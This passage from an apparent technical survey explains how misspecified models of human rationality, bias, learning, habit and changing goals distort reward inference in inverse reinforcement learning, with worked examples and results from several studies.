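Watching for longer makes this worse. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, that tea is worth 1 more than coffee or the reverse, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each coffee multiplies the odds that coffee is worth more by e, and each tea divides them by e. After ten drinks, three of them tea, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. After a hundred drinks in the same proportions, they are e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

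The fit does not reveal the mistake either. Skalse and Abate show that with unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward whose predicted behaviour equals the observed behaviour. With d = −0.85 the model predicts tea 30% of the time, which is exactly right. In longer tasks there may be no reward that reproduces the behaviour exactly. For that case, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that the observer's probabilities concentrate on the candidates whose predictions come closest to the true frequencies. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost by using the candidate's predictions in place of the true ones. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves related large-sample results without the usual smoothness assumptions, for models whose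 log-likelihood is concave. The maximum-entropy model has that property when the dynamics are deterministic. These theorems concern predictions, and the reward that predicts best can be far from the true one.

Steinhardt and Evans show that an observer can predict almost all of a person's behaviour and still be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose someone does dull work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who assumes that they enjoy dull work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. An observer who understands the goal could get all 100 days right, but small errors in their account of the plan might bring them below 99%. Choosing the more accurate observer would then mean choosing the one who is wrong about the goal.

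Adding demonstrators does not help either if they share a weakness. Kim and colleagues simulated travellers on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. Each traveller knew about one portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. They scored each recovered reward by how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under it, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). For the maximum-entropy model, the average shortfall was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with 20. Together the 20 travellers knew every portal, but 19 of them behaved as if any given portal weren't there. When each new traveller instead knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall dropped from 0.594 to 0.330.

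Kim and colleagues prove that giving the better demonstrators a higher β does not always solve this. Their example is a choice between two actions whose rewards differ by at most 1. One demonstrator nearly always picks the right action and the rest always pick the wrong one. If the observer assigns β = 5 to the good demonstrator and β = 0.5 to the others, then by their formula 22 poor demonstrators are enough to make the wrong action look at least 0.5 better. This happens because the observer expects nearly random choices from demonstrators with a low β, and so treats their consistent mistakes as evidence that the wrong action is better.

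### When only the scale is wrong

The first two rows of the table are less troubling than the third. In both, the worker follows the exponential rule, but with a different β from the one the observer assumes. Since the real difference is 1, the careful worker has β = 2.94 and the hurried one has β = 0.41. The observer assumes β = 1 for both, so it correctly infers which option each worker prefers but misjudges how strongly.

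The same holds for longer tasks, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. An observer with the wrong β therefore matches the behaviour by adjusting the reward to compensate:

inferred reward = (true β / assumed β) × true reward

plus whatever shaping the data leave open. As long as the true β is positive and constant, this changes nothing about which plan is best. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by positive scaling, shaping, and one further change, which moves reward between the possible random outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. The worker with the confusing labels falls outside this result. To explain 30% tea with the true preference, the observer would need β = −0.85, which describes someone who tends to choose whatever they like less.

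In practice, the scale often matters. In the commuter example, a wrong β made an indifferent commuter appear to like or dislike the Park. The observer already knew the other rewards in fixed units, so the error could only affect the estimated Park bonus. The same problem arises whenever someone compares an inferred reward with a separately measured quantity. Suppose fetching tea carries a penalty of 0.7 for an assistant. The trip is worthwhile if the worker values tea at 1 more than coffee, but an assistant that has inferred a difference of 0.41 from the hurried worker's choices will not go.

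Combining rewards from several people raises the same problem. Suppose the office can stock only one drink and wants to maximise the total reward for two colleagues. The first prefers tea by 1 and picks it 95% of the time. The second prefers coffee by 2 but is always in a hurry, and picks it only 60% of the time. With β = 1 for both, the observer infers a preference of 2.94 for tea and 0.41 for coffee. It therefore stocks tea, although coffee would have been the better choice, because it gives more weight to the colleague who presses buttons more carefully.

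When the observer has prior beliefs about the size of rewards, a wrong β can also distort the ratios between them. If the assumed β is three times too low, true differences of 0.5 and 1 look like 1.5 and 3. An observer who is sure that no difference exceeds 1 will settle on 1 for both and conclude that the person cares about them equally. Pooling data from situations where the same person has different values of β also distorts the ratios, so a person whose error rate changes over time needs separate treatment.

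### Putting biases into the Bellman equation

The tea drinker example covered one bias in a single decision. Studying more biases in longer tasks requires knowing the true reward, which nobody can observe in a real person, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They started with the Bellman equation, the formula for optimal long-run values introduced with the commuter's walk, and altered one part at a time to produce eight biases, each with a number that sets its strength.

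| Part altered | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann rationality | Picks better actions more often, but not always; β sets how often |
| Outcome probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales; with n = 3, an 80–20 gamble feels like 98–2 |
| Outcome probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value), then rescales; with ω = 1, an even chance of 1 or 0 feels like a 73% chance of 1 |
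| Reward | Prospect bias | Compresses large rewards and multiplies losses by c; with c = 2, a gain of 10 feels like 2.4 and a loss of 10 like −4.8 |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment along the way and not the total |
| Discounting | Three forms of myopia | Gives later rewards too little weight |

Chan and colleagues ran their main tests on 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions, where every action led to one of two random states. Three states carried an unknown reward with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated the probability of each candidate exactly by Bayes' rule, so approximation error could not explain a bad result. They also used a small gridworld and a simulated driving task.

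The observer's score was the log loss, which is −log of the probability the observer finally gave to the true reward, so lower is better. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, an observer who learns nothing scores log 64, or 4.16. One who becomes confident in a wrong candidate and leaves only 0.1% for the true one scores 6.9, which is worse than never having looked at the data.

When the simulated person had a systematic bias but the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, inference could be worse than keeping the prior, the probabilities the observer started with. Chan and colleagues show this comparison in a chart without stating the numbers, but they report that the harm from a wrong model far exceeded the differences between correctly modelled biases. Using the wrong model also did great harm in the driving task.

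In one case from the gridworld, the map has 5 × 5 cells of ice, holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. The simulated person plans at most four moves ahead, and only the bottom reward is close enough to appear in such a plan, so they head for it however much the top reward is worth. The observer assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational and would take that route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so it concludes that the two are close in value. If the top reward is actually worth 4 and the bottom one 1, the observer has mistaken the effect of a short planning horizon for a preference.

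Some of the harm may come from how Chan and colleagues set up the comparison. The observer held β at 10 and the candidate rewards had fixed sizes, so it could not attribute surprising behaviour to greater carelessness, as an observer who also estimates β could. Estimating β is not always enough, though. Steinhardt and Evans let the noise level vary in a simulation of someone putting off a task, and after six days their model was still very confident that the person did not care about the task.

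Kim and colleagues found something similar with a language model. They trained it on demonstrations to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each demonstrator knew only one tool and made a dummy call in place of the others. When trained with the maximum-entropy method, the model scored the best answer above a slightly flawed one in only 32.3% of comparisons on average, whereas scoring every answer the same would have given 50%.

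The observer's model of a bias doesn't have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often made much better inferences than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer could also mistake simulated people who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps for people who discounted the future too steeply, or the reverse, and still make better inferences than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

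### Why a known bias can reveal more than perfect planning

Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knows a person's bias exactly can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfect planner. They had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from. A biased person's behaviour may vary among many different rewards under which a perfect planner may do the same thing.

In the gridworld, suppose the larger reward is worth 4 and the observer wants to know whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A perfect planner takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward in both cases, so the observer can't learn the smaller one's value from the route. Someone who plans only five moves ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer who knows about this limit can tell the two cases apart. Optimism can also help the observer. Beside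 a hole, a perfect planner steps away from it whichever reward is larger, while a strong optimist ignores the risk and moves up or down toward the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

In the random decision processes, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a perfect planner, given 30 steps of behaviour. Strong optimism (ω = 3.16) helped most, followed by the illusion-of-control model at n = 0.1, where people actually underestimate their control and treat all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then Boltzmann rationality at β = 10. These differences were statistically significant, but the test compared perfect planning with only the most informative strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result does not show that a typical bias helps.

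Chan and colleagues give a short proof that random noise can also help an observer infer a reward. One action has an unknown reward of 1, 2, 3 or more, and the other has a reward of 0. A perfect planner always takes the first action, so its choices don't reveal how large the unknown reward is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the first action 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. Each possible reward produces a different frequency, so an observer who knows the frequencies exactly can identify the reward. With finite data, this advantage shrinks quickly as the reward grows. If the reward is 10, the person picks the worse action about 4.5 times in 100,000, and if it is 11, about 1.7 times, so few observers could collect enough data to tell the two apart.

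The driving task had a similar pattern. A simulated driver tried to merge between two slower cars while keeping to a target speed, and the observer had to infer which of four possible weights the driver placed on speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knew which. When planning 7 steps ahead, the driver merged between the cars under all four weights. When planning 3 or 5 steps ahead, a driver with a high enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake the car in front.

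| Measure | Driver plans 3 steps | Driver plans 5 steps | Driver plans 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of recovered weights to true weights | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from recovered weights | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. The observer learned almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon. Watching the driver with the shortest horizon reduced the loss to about log 2, the same loss as if the observer had ruled out two of the four weights.

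The last two rows come from a different method, continuous inverse optimal control, which searches for a single best-fitting set of weights. A similarity of 1 means the recovered weights have the right proportions. A return of 1 matches the best possible trajectory, and 0 matches driving straight ahead at constant speed. Chan and colleagues started each search from the true weights, so the 0.999 does not show that the method could have found them unaided. With the longest horizon, the search moved away from the true weights. These figures cover one traffic scene and, for the second method, one true set of weights.

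The driver who leaves the road reveals the most about what they care about, but a robot learning to drive well would do better to imitate the driver with a horizon of 7. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but did not test this with real people. The gain in information also depends on a precise model of the bias. An approximate model can avoid much of the damage from assuming Boltzmann rationality, but it may not be accurate enough to make a biased person more informative than a perfect planner.

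### How real demonstrations differ from simulated ones

Many studies of imitation and inverse reinforcement learning use computer-generated demonstrations, produced either by a trained agent or by adding random noise to good behaviour. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether such demonstrations are a good substitute for human ones. They trained more than 500,000 agents by adversarial imitation, which relies on a discriminator like the one described in the previous section. In two of their tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they could compare human demonstrations with those of a trained agent.

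The standard behavioural models leave out several features of the human demonstrations. People sometimes paused to think, so in some states the most common action was to do nothing. Their next action could depend on more than the current state. They also decided when the task was finished, and might stop just before the door was fully open. Some of the hammering demonstrations scored so poorly that they had probably failed. An observer who fits a reward by matching frequencies would read the pauses as a preference for staying still, and the early stops as a sign that a nearly open door is good enough.

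These differences affected which design choices worked best. With computer-generated demonstrations, the best reward for training the agent was log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses this form. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) worked better. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the first form puts no limit on the penalty for visiting a state the demonstrator never visited, while the second limits it. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states usually helped with computer-generated data and hurt with human data.

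Part of the gap came from the set-up rather than human psychology. The people had no time limit, but the agents always ran for exactly 200 steps, so an agent could not always reproduce what the person did. Orsini and colleagues measured how well the agents performed the tasks, not whether the learned rewards matched what the people wanted. Because they had only two tasks, they decline to draw general conclusions about which design is best, but they warn that methods tested only on computer-generated demonstrations may perform poorly with people.

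*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports similar difficulties with human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The paper tests several existing imitation methods, which appeared unable to learn from the demonstrations, and its own new method, which did clearly better. The comparison used only this one game, with results averaged over three training runs.

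Simulated teachers can score about as well as people on average without making the same kinds of mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) compared people with simulated teachers whose actions contained uniform random noise. In a task set at a road intersection, people earned an average reward of 12.3 and the simulated teachers 13.1. In a pole-balancing task, people averaged 30.3 and the simulated teachers 26.6. The paper took this as evidence that the simulated teachers performed roughly as well as people, but cautioned that synthetic data may never capture the kinds of mistakes that real users make.

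An observer can infer very different rewards from people with similar scores. Suppose a person faces two separate choices equally often, and in each the right option is worth 1 more than the wrong one. If the person errs 35% of the time on both, an observer with β = 1 infers a difference of 0.62 for each. Someone else who errs 5% of the time on the first choice and 65% on the second has the same average score, but the observer infers differences of 2.94 and −0.62, getting the second preference backwards.

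## Skill, attention and habits that vary over time

The biased people in the previous section made the same kinds of mistake from beginning to end. Real demonstrators improve with practice, tire, get distracted and fall into habits, so their mistakes depend on when the observer happens to watch. The standard behavioural models make no allowance for this. In all of them, the demonstrator's contribution to the probability of a record of n steps is a product with one factor per step:

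π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

The formula uses the same policy π in every factor, so it assumes that the demonstrator never gets better or worse at the task. Each factor also depends only on the current state, so errors are independent, and a bad choice yesterday does not make the same choice more likely today. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that the maximum-entropy model makes this independence assumption. In a task with a deadline, the policy can also depend on the time left, but β and the reward stay fixed.

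### Choices made while tired

Suppose a shopper values a bag of rice and a jar of honey at 1 each, and each product sits beside a look-alike that is worth nothing to them. The shopper always reaches the rice early in the trip and picks the right product 95% of the time. They reach the honey late, when they are tired, and pick correctly only 60% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers a value of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the rice and log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for the honey. An assistant that relies on these values would give up as many as seven jars of honey for one bag of rice, which would leave the shopper worse off by 6.

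This error arises because the shopper's reliability changes between one product and the other. If the shopper were equally tired throughout the trip, the observer would infer 0.41 for both products and correctly trade them one for one. Assuming a different β doesn't help, because it multiplies both estimates by the same factor, so the rice still looks 7.3 times as valuable as the honey.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods still require their designer to choose a single β. In its gridworld tests, with β levels from random to optimal, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's β was safer than overestimating it. This finding is useful when one β fits the whole record, which is not the case for the shopper.

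Varying the order of the shopping partly helps. If the shopper reaches each product early on half the trips and late on the other half, they get each right 77.5% of the time, and the observer correctly infers equal values (1.24 each). But if the honey is really worth 2, the shopper gets it right 99.7% of the time when fresh and 69% when tired, or 84.5% on average. The observer then infers a value of 1.69 for the honey, which is only 1.37 times the value inferred for the rice, when the true ratio is 2.

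To correct the estimates, the observer needs to know β at each point in the trip. The original record, with the rice always first, cannot supply it, because these two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | β early | β late | Value of rice | Value of honey | Right product, rice | Right product, honey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper tires | 2.94 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| The shopper prefers rice | 1 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.41 | 95% | 60% |

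### Letting reliability depend on the situation

Lerner proposes replacing the constant β with a function β(s), so that a person can be reliable in some states and unreliable in others. A trajectory's probability becomes

P(τ) = exp(Σ β(s)R(s)) / Z, summed over the states visited

The reliability β(s) and the reward R(s) are both weighted sums of state features. Only their product affects behaviour, so one person's record is not enough to tell which factor is the reward and which is the reliability. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share the same reward but differ in the states where they are reliable.

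Even that may not be enough. Suppose a second shopper picks the right product 95% of the time for both rice and honey. If the two shoppers have the same values, the reliability of at least one of them must differ between the products. The first shopper may have become tired. Or honey may be worth less than rice, and the second shopper may have taken extra care over it. Ruling out the second explanation requires a further restriction on how reliability can vary.

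Another drawback of the formula is that β(s) multiplies the reward a person collects in a state instead of controlling the quality of the decision they make there. If walkers often take the wrong turn at a confusing junction that has no reward of its own, lowering β there changes nothing, because it multiplies a reward of zero. The model still predicts that walkers will choose the turn as carefully as before.

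Lerner planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but did not run those experiments. The only result is preliminary and comes from a gridworld, where simulated agents behaved exactly as the formula describes. The observer recovered their reward weights of 0 and 1 and reliability weights of 1 and 100 from a small set of candidates. This shows that the calculation can work when its assumptions hold, but gives no evidence about people. Lerner adds that one assumption, that a person's trajectories are independent of each other, would fail if people gained skill during data collection.

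A related model does have tests on human data, though it learns a policy and not a reward. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator an expertise ρ between 0 and 1 in each state. The demonstrator's action probabilities are a mixture of the best policy π* and random choice among the available actions:

π(a | s) = ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

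The model learns ρ and π* together by maximising the probability of the demonstrations, using a record of who gave each one. It did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames performed by humans, with an average improvement of 7%. These comparisons don't isolate how much of the gain came from letting expertise vary by state.

A learner can also confuse the demonstrators' expertise with the best policy. Suppose every demonstrator goes left 80% of the time in some state. They could all be experts following a best policy that goes left 80% of the time, or the best policy could be always to go left and they could all have an expertise of 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the best policy if it already knows which skills each state requires and the states overlap enough in those skills, because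 the demonstrators' expertise in one state then limits what it can be in others. The model's lowest level of expertise is random choice, so it cannot represent a demonstrator who is reliably wrong.

Attention can be uneven within a single movement as well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. They do care about the laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard. With a separate βᵢ for each feature, the model is

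P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢfᵢ(τ))

where θᵢ is the importance of feature i and fᵢ(τ) its total along the trajectory. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ predicts the same behaviour, so the robot cannot tell whether the person didn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it. A large variation in distance between demonstrations is a warning sign, but both explanations predict it. Merker and colleagues have the robot say which feature it is unsure about and ask for new demonstrations that take it into account. The robot then assigns different values of β to the earlier and later demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward better than random queries or simply collecting more demonstrations.

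### Watching someone learn

People new to a task do not yet know which actions lead to what they want. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied what happens when the observer ignores this, and what the observer can gain by accounting for it. Their simulated learners start with an estimate of zero for the long-run value of each action in each state. They choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, using their estimates in place of the true values, and revise the estimates after each trajectory.

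The learners differ in the target they use to update their value estimates. A Q-learner moves its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value it currently estimates for the next state. A direct-evaluation learner moves its estimate towards the discounted total of the rewards it went on to receive. A third type blends the two targets in a proportion set by λ, which ranges from 0 (pure Q-learning) to 1 (pure direct evaluation).

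An observer who knows the demonstrator's learning rule can simulate one learner for each candidate reward function. The observer gives each learner the demonstrator's experiences, scored by that learner's reward function, and computes the probability that it would take the demonstrator's next actions. The candidates whose learners best predict the changes in the demonstrator's behaviour become more probable.

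In the simplest example, a person presses button A or B on a machine and receives an apple or a banana. A usually gives an apple and B a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps them. Suppose the person values the fruit they like at 1 and the other at −1, and judges a button by what it gave them last time. Their first press reveals nothing about their taste, because they know nothing about the buttons. If A then gives an apple and β = 1, someone who likes apples presses A again with probability 73%, and someone who likes bananas with probability 27%. So the second press does reveal something about their taste, whatever the value of ε.

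When a person already knows the machine, how much their choices reveal about their preferences depends on ε. At ε = 0.5, both buttons give each fruit half the time, so the person has no reason to prefer either button, and their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. Someone still learning the machine reveals a preference at ε = 0.5 only because they mistake chance for a pattern. An observer who understands this mistake can infer the preference from it, as with the short-sighted driver in the previous section.

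Watching someone learn can also help distinguish between rewards that produce the same skilled behaviour. In the commuter example, a shaped reward of 8 for entering the Park and −11 for leaving it led to the same behaviour as the original reward. Suppose a newcomer to the city starts with all estimates at zero, happens to walk through the Park on the first day, and revises their estimates by Q-learning. Their estimate for the Park path moves towards −1 under the original reward, which makes them less likely to take it again, but towards 8 under the shaped reward, which makes them more likely to.

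Giles and Chan tested this in an environment with four states and three actions, using four rewards that differed only by shaping. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose behaviour had settled gave the observer no information about which reward was correct. When the demonstrator was learning by direct evaluation, with β = 5, the observer became almost certain of the correct reward within 500 trajectories.

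However, the observer must know what the learner believed at the start. If the newcomer with the shaped reward had arrived expecting a future return of −10 from being in the Park, their estimate for the Park path would move towards 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1, as it would under the original reward. The same learning could therefore come from either reward, depending on the person's initial expectations.

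The harm from ignoring learning was clearest in a 5 × 5 gridworld with a hole and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. There were 25 candidate reward functions, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When the demonstrator was a Q-learner with β = 2 but the observer assumed its behaviour was settled, the average probability of the true reward function was still barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. That average does not show whether the observer's probability stayed spread across the candidates or became concentrated on wrong ones. The opposite mistake, treating a settled demonstrator as a learner, was about as harmful.

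The earliest trajectories misled the observer most. As the learner's behaviour settled, the mismatch shrank and each new trajectory became more useful. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

The observer's model of learning did not have to be exact. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most severe mismatches gave results as bad as assuming no learning. In these tests the observer was always given the correct β, which makes its task easier than it would be with a real person.

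When the observer used the right model for each demonstrator, either a learner or a settled demonstrator could be more informative, depending on the setting. In the gridworld, the learner could reveal more at β = 2, and the settled demonstrator revealed more at β = 10. In randomly generated environments with three to six states, each learner trajectory contained less information on average, but 200 of them together contained more. Giles and Chan explain that a settled demonstrator gives the same kind of information each time, about what a good trajectory looks like, while a learner's changes in behaviour give many different pieces of information about the outcomes it has just experienced.

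All these demonstrators were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn in a similar way. Later work relies less on a known learning rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) take a small number of trajectories from different stages of an agent's learning, clone the policy at each stage, and train a neural network to estimate the reward from the clones. Their test learner was also artificial. Giles and Chan also describe an earlier method that assumes a learner's later actions are better than its earlier ones. For the tired shopper, that assumption would be backwards, and the observer would treat the careless final choices as the most expert.

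### Twenty identical mistakes

A person whose skill is constant can still violate the second assumption, that errors are independent. Suppose a commuter can take the bus or the tram to work, and the tram is better by 1. The observer does not know this and thinks it equally likely that the bus is better by 1. The commuter takes the bus twenty days in a row.

With β = 1, each bus ride makes the odds that the bus is better e times as high, as each coffee choice did for coffee in the previous section. If the twenty choices are independent, the odds reach e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. But if the commuter chose only on the first day, with no more care than they would give to a single trip, and then took the bus out of habit, the other nineteen rides add no information and the odds are only e, or about 2.7 to 1. If the commuter works five days a week and reconsiders every Monday, there are four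 decisions, and the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

The observer should therefore count decisions rather than actions. This applies to good habits too, because twenty tram rides from a single decision are weak evidence that the tram is better. The standard model makes the observer too confident in both cases, but the harm is greater when the habit is a mistake, because odds of 485 million to 1 outweigh even strong prior knowledge.

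Laidlaw and Dragan propose a model of habits, the Boltzmann policy distribution. Instead of choosing each trajectory with a probability that depends on its return, the person chooses a whole policy:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The person then keeps to that policy, so their past actions are evidence about which policy it is, and hence about what they will do next.

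In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a person takes route A to work on four days running, although route B is shorter. The maximum-entropy model still predicts B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats the first four as unrelated accidents. To see how the policy model differs, suppose there are only two routes and three possible policies, with these probabilities:

| Policy | Probability before watching | Chance of four days on A | Probability afterwards |
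|---|---|---|---|
| Always take B | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| Always take A | 10% | 1 | 89% |
| Choose at random each day | 20% | 1/16 | 11% |

The model initially gives route A a 20% chance on any day, and after the four days of data it gives A a 94% chance on the fifth.

A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over them with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. Each list stands for one policy, or one simulated person with consistent habits. Training rewards the network for producing varied policies that earn a high return. Variety is hard to calculate directly, so a second network estimates it by learning to distinguish these policies from a reference set. The reference set is weighted towards policies that nearly always take the same action in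 the same state.

Laidlaw and Dragan then draw 50,000 policies from the distribution, simulate a game with each, and train a sequence model on these games to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far. None of this uses human data, but it requires knowing the reward.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, in three kitchen layouts. Each game lasted about three minutes. The maximum-entropy model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model predicted them nearly as well as a behaviour cloning model trained on many games by other people. For each layout, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player returning to the same situation several times and making the same poor move. The policy model adapted to these repetitions, while the maximum-entropy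 model kept predicting a different action.

Part of this advantage arises because most of the players' recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting it often. A version of the policy model that had no information about the reward seemed almost as good as the full one until Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions. Without them, the maximum-entropy model improved but was still worse than the policy model and behaviour cloning, and the policy model was slightly less accurate than cloning.

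Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside each model of human behaviour, then paired them with a simulated player cloned from human data. Partners trained with the policy model consistently earned more than those trained with the maximum-entropy model. Giving them a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, so the benefit apparently did not come from adapting to each player's habits during the game. It may have come from practising with a wide range of habits beforehand.

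These results concern prediction and teamwork when the reward is known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour under a known reward cannot correctly infer an unknown one. They expect their model to be better at inferring rewards too, but leave testing this to future work.

Such a test would have to establish how much the person thought was at stake when the habit formed. J(π) adds up rewards over the whole future. If the bus commuter weighs all twenty days in advance, the wrong habit has a total loss of 20 rather than 1. With β = 1 and only the two fixed habits available, the odds in favour of the bus are e²⁰ again. The policy model therefore gives the weaker odds of e only if β is twenty times smaller or the commuter considered just one day. The model drops the assumption of independent errors but still assumes that the person never changes policy during the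 record.

### When the reward itself changes

A demonstrator's goals can also change. A thirsty animal looks for water, drinks, and then wants something else. Fitting one fixed reward to such behaviour can fail completely. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, note that if a demonstrator alternates between conflicting subgoals, Ng and Russell's method is likely to return the all-zero reward. They instead divide the record into periods and fit a separate reward to each. They demonstrate this on a simulated snake that chases one target after another, with the switching times known in advance.

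Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change gradually. They describe it with a few goal maps, each of which assigns a reward to every location, and weights that change over time:

Rₜ(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Here u₁ might be a map with a high reward at a water spout and u₂ one with a high reward at home. The method assumes the weights change little between steps, and it alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until both converge.

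Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to mice moving freely in the dark through a maze with 127 locations. For the thirsty mice, they used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories, fitted the model to 160 of them and tested it on the other 40. The clustering happened to exclude roughly the first 25 trajectories of each animal, which was acceptable because they were not studying learning. The method found a water map whose weight started high and fell, and a home map whose weight rose. It predicted the held-out trajectories much better than methods with a fixed reward.

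The model has no separate β. Ashwood and colleagues explain that the size of the weights plays that role, since larger weights make behaviour more consistent and smaller ones make it more random. A fall in competence therefore changes the fitted weights in the same way as a fall in desire. Suppose a mouse wants water just as much throughout the night, with a value of 1, but its β drops from 2.94 to 0.41 as it tires. The fitted weight on water also drops from 2.94 to 0.41, just as it would if the mouse had drunk its fill. If the observer analysed the tired shopper's record in the same way, they would conclude that the shopper gradually stopped caring what was in the basket.

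Comparing several weights gives a partial check. A change in a single shared β multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it cannot make the weight on home rise while the weight on water falls. The mice showed this pattern, so a general increase in carelessness cannot be the whole explanation. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the pattern to the mice becoming less thirsty and more tired. But the weight on home overtook the weight on water only about six seconds into a trajectory, which is very little time to tire. A mouse that always planned to drink and then go home would produce the same pattern, because its location does not show whether it has already drunk.

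Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, address this by letting the reward depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one. In their model, the mouse switches between modes, each with its own reward. On recordings from the same maze, they found three modes, which they labelled water, home and explore. They assume that the mice act optimally for whichever reward is active, because the animals had learned the best route to the water within the first of the seven hours. Under this assumption, any lapse must appear as the pursuit of a different goal. For example, a mouse lost in the dark might look like one that wanted to explore. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the mice may not have known the whole maze.

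The more freely the reward can change, the less certain the inference becomes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* showed how much ambiguity a fixed reward already leaves. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that similar ambiguities can arise at every time step when the reward changes. At the extreme, an observer could explain any action, however clumsy, by supposing that the person briefly wanted its result. Researchers therefore add restrictions, such as slow change, few switches, or a small set of features that all the rewards share. These restrictions reduce the ambiguity, but they don't separate goals from competence, because fatigue can also set in slowly and a distraction can begin abruptly.

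*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) compared a model with sudden switches between rewards to the model of Ashwood and colleagues, in which rewards change gradually. The model with sudden switches predicted behaviour better, both in the maze recordings and in a simulation designed to contain such switches. In the simulation, however, the new method was already ahead when both methods used a single fixed reward, so part of its advantage came from the fitting procedure rather than the form of the change. Both methods also treat every change in behaviour as a change in reward, so the comparison could not have provided evidence for a change in skill.

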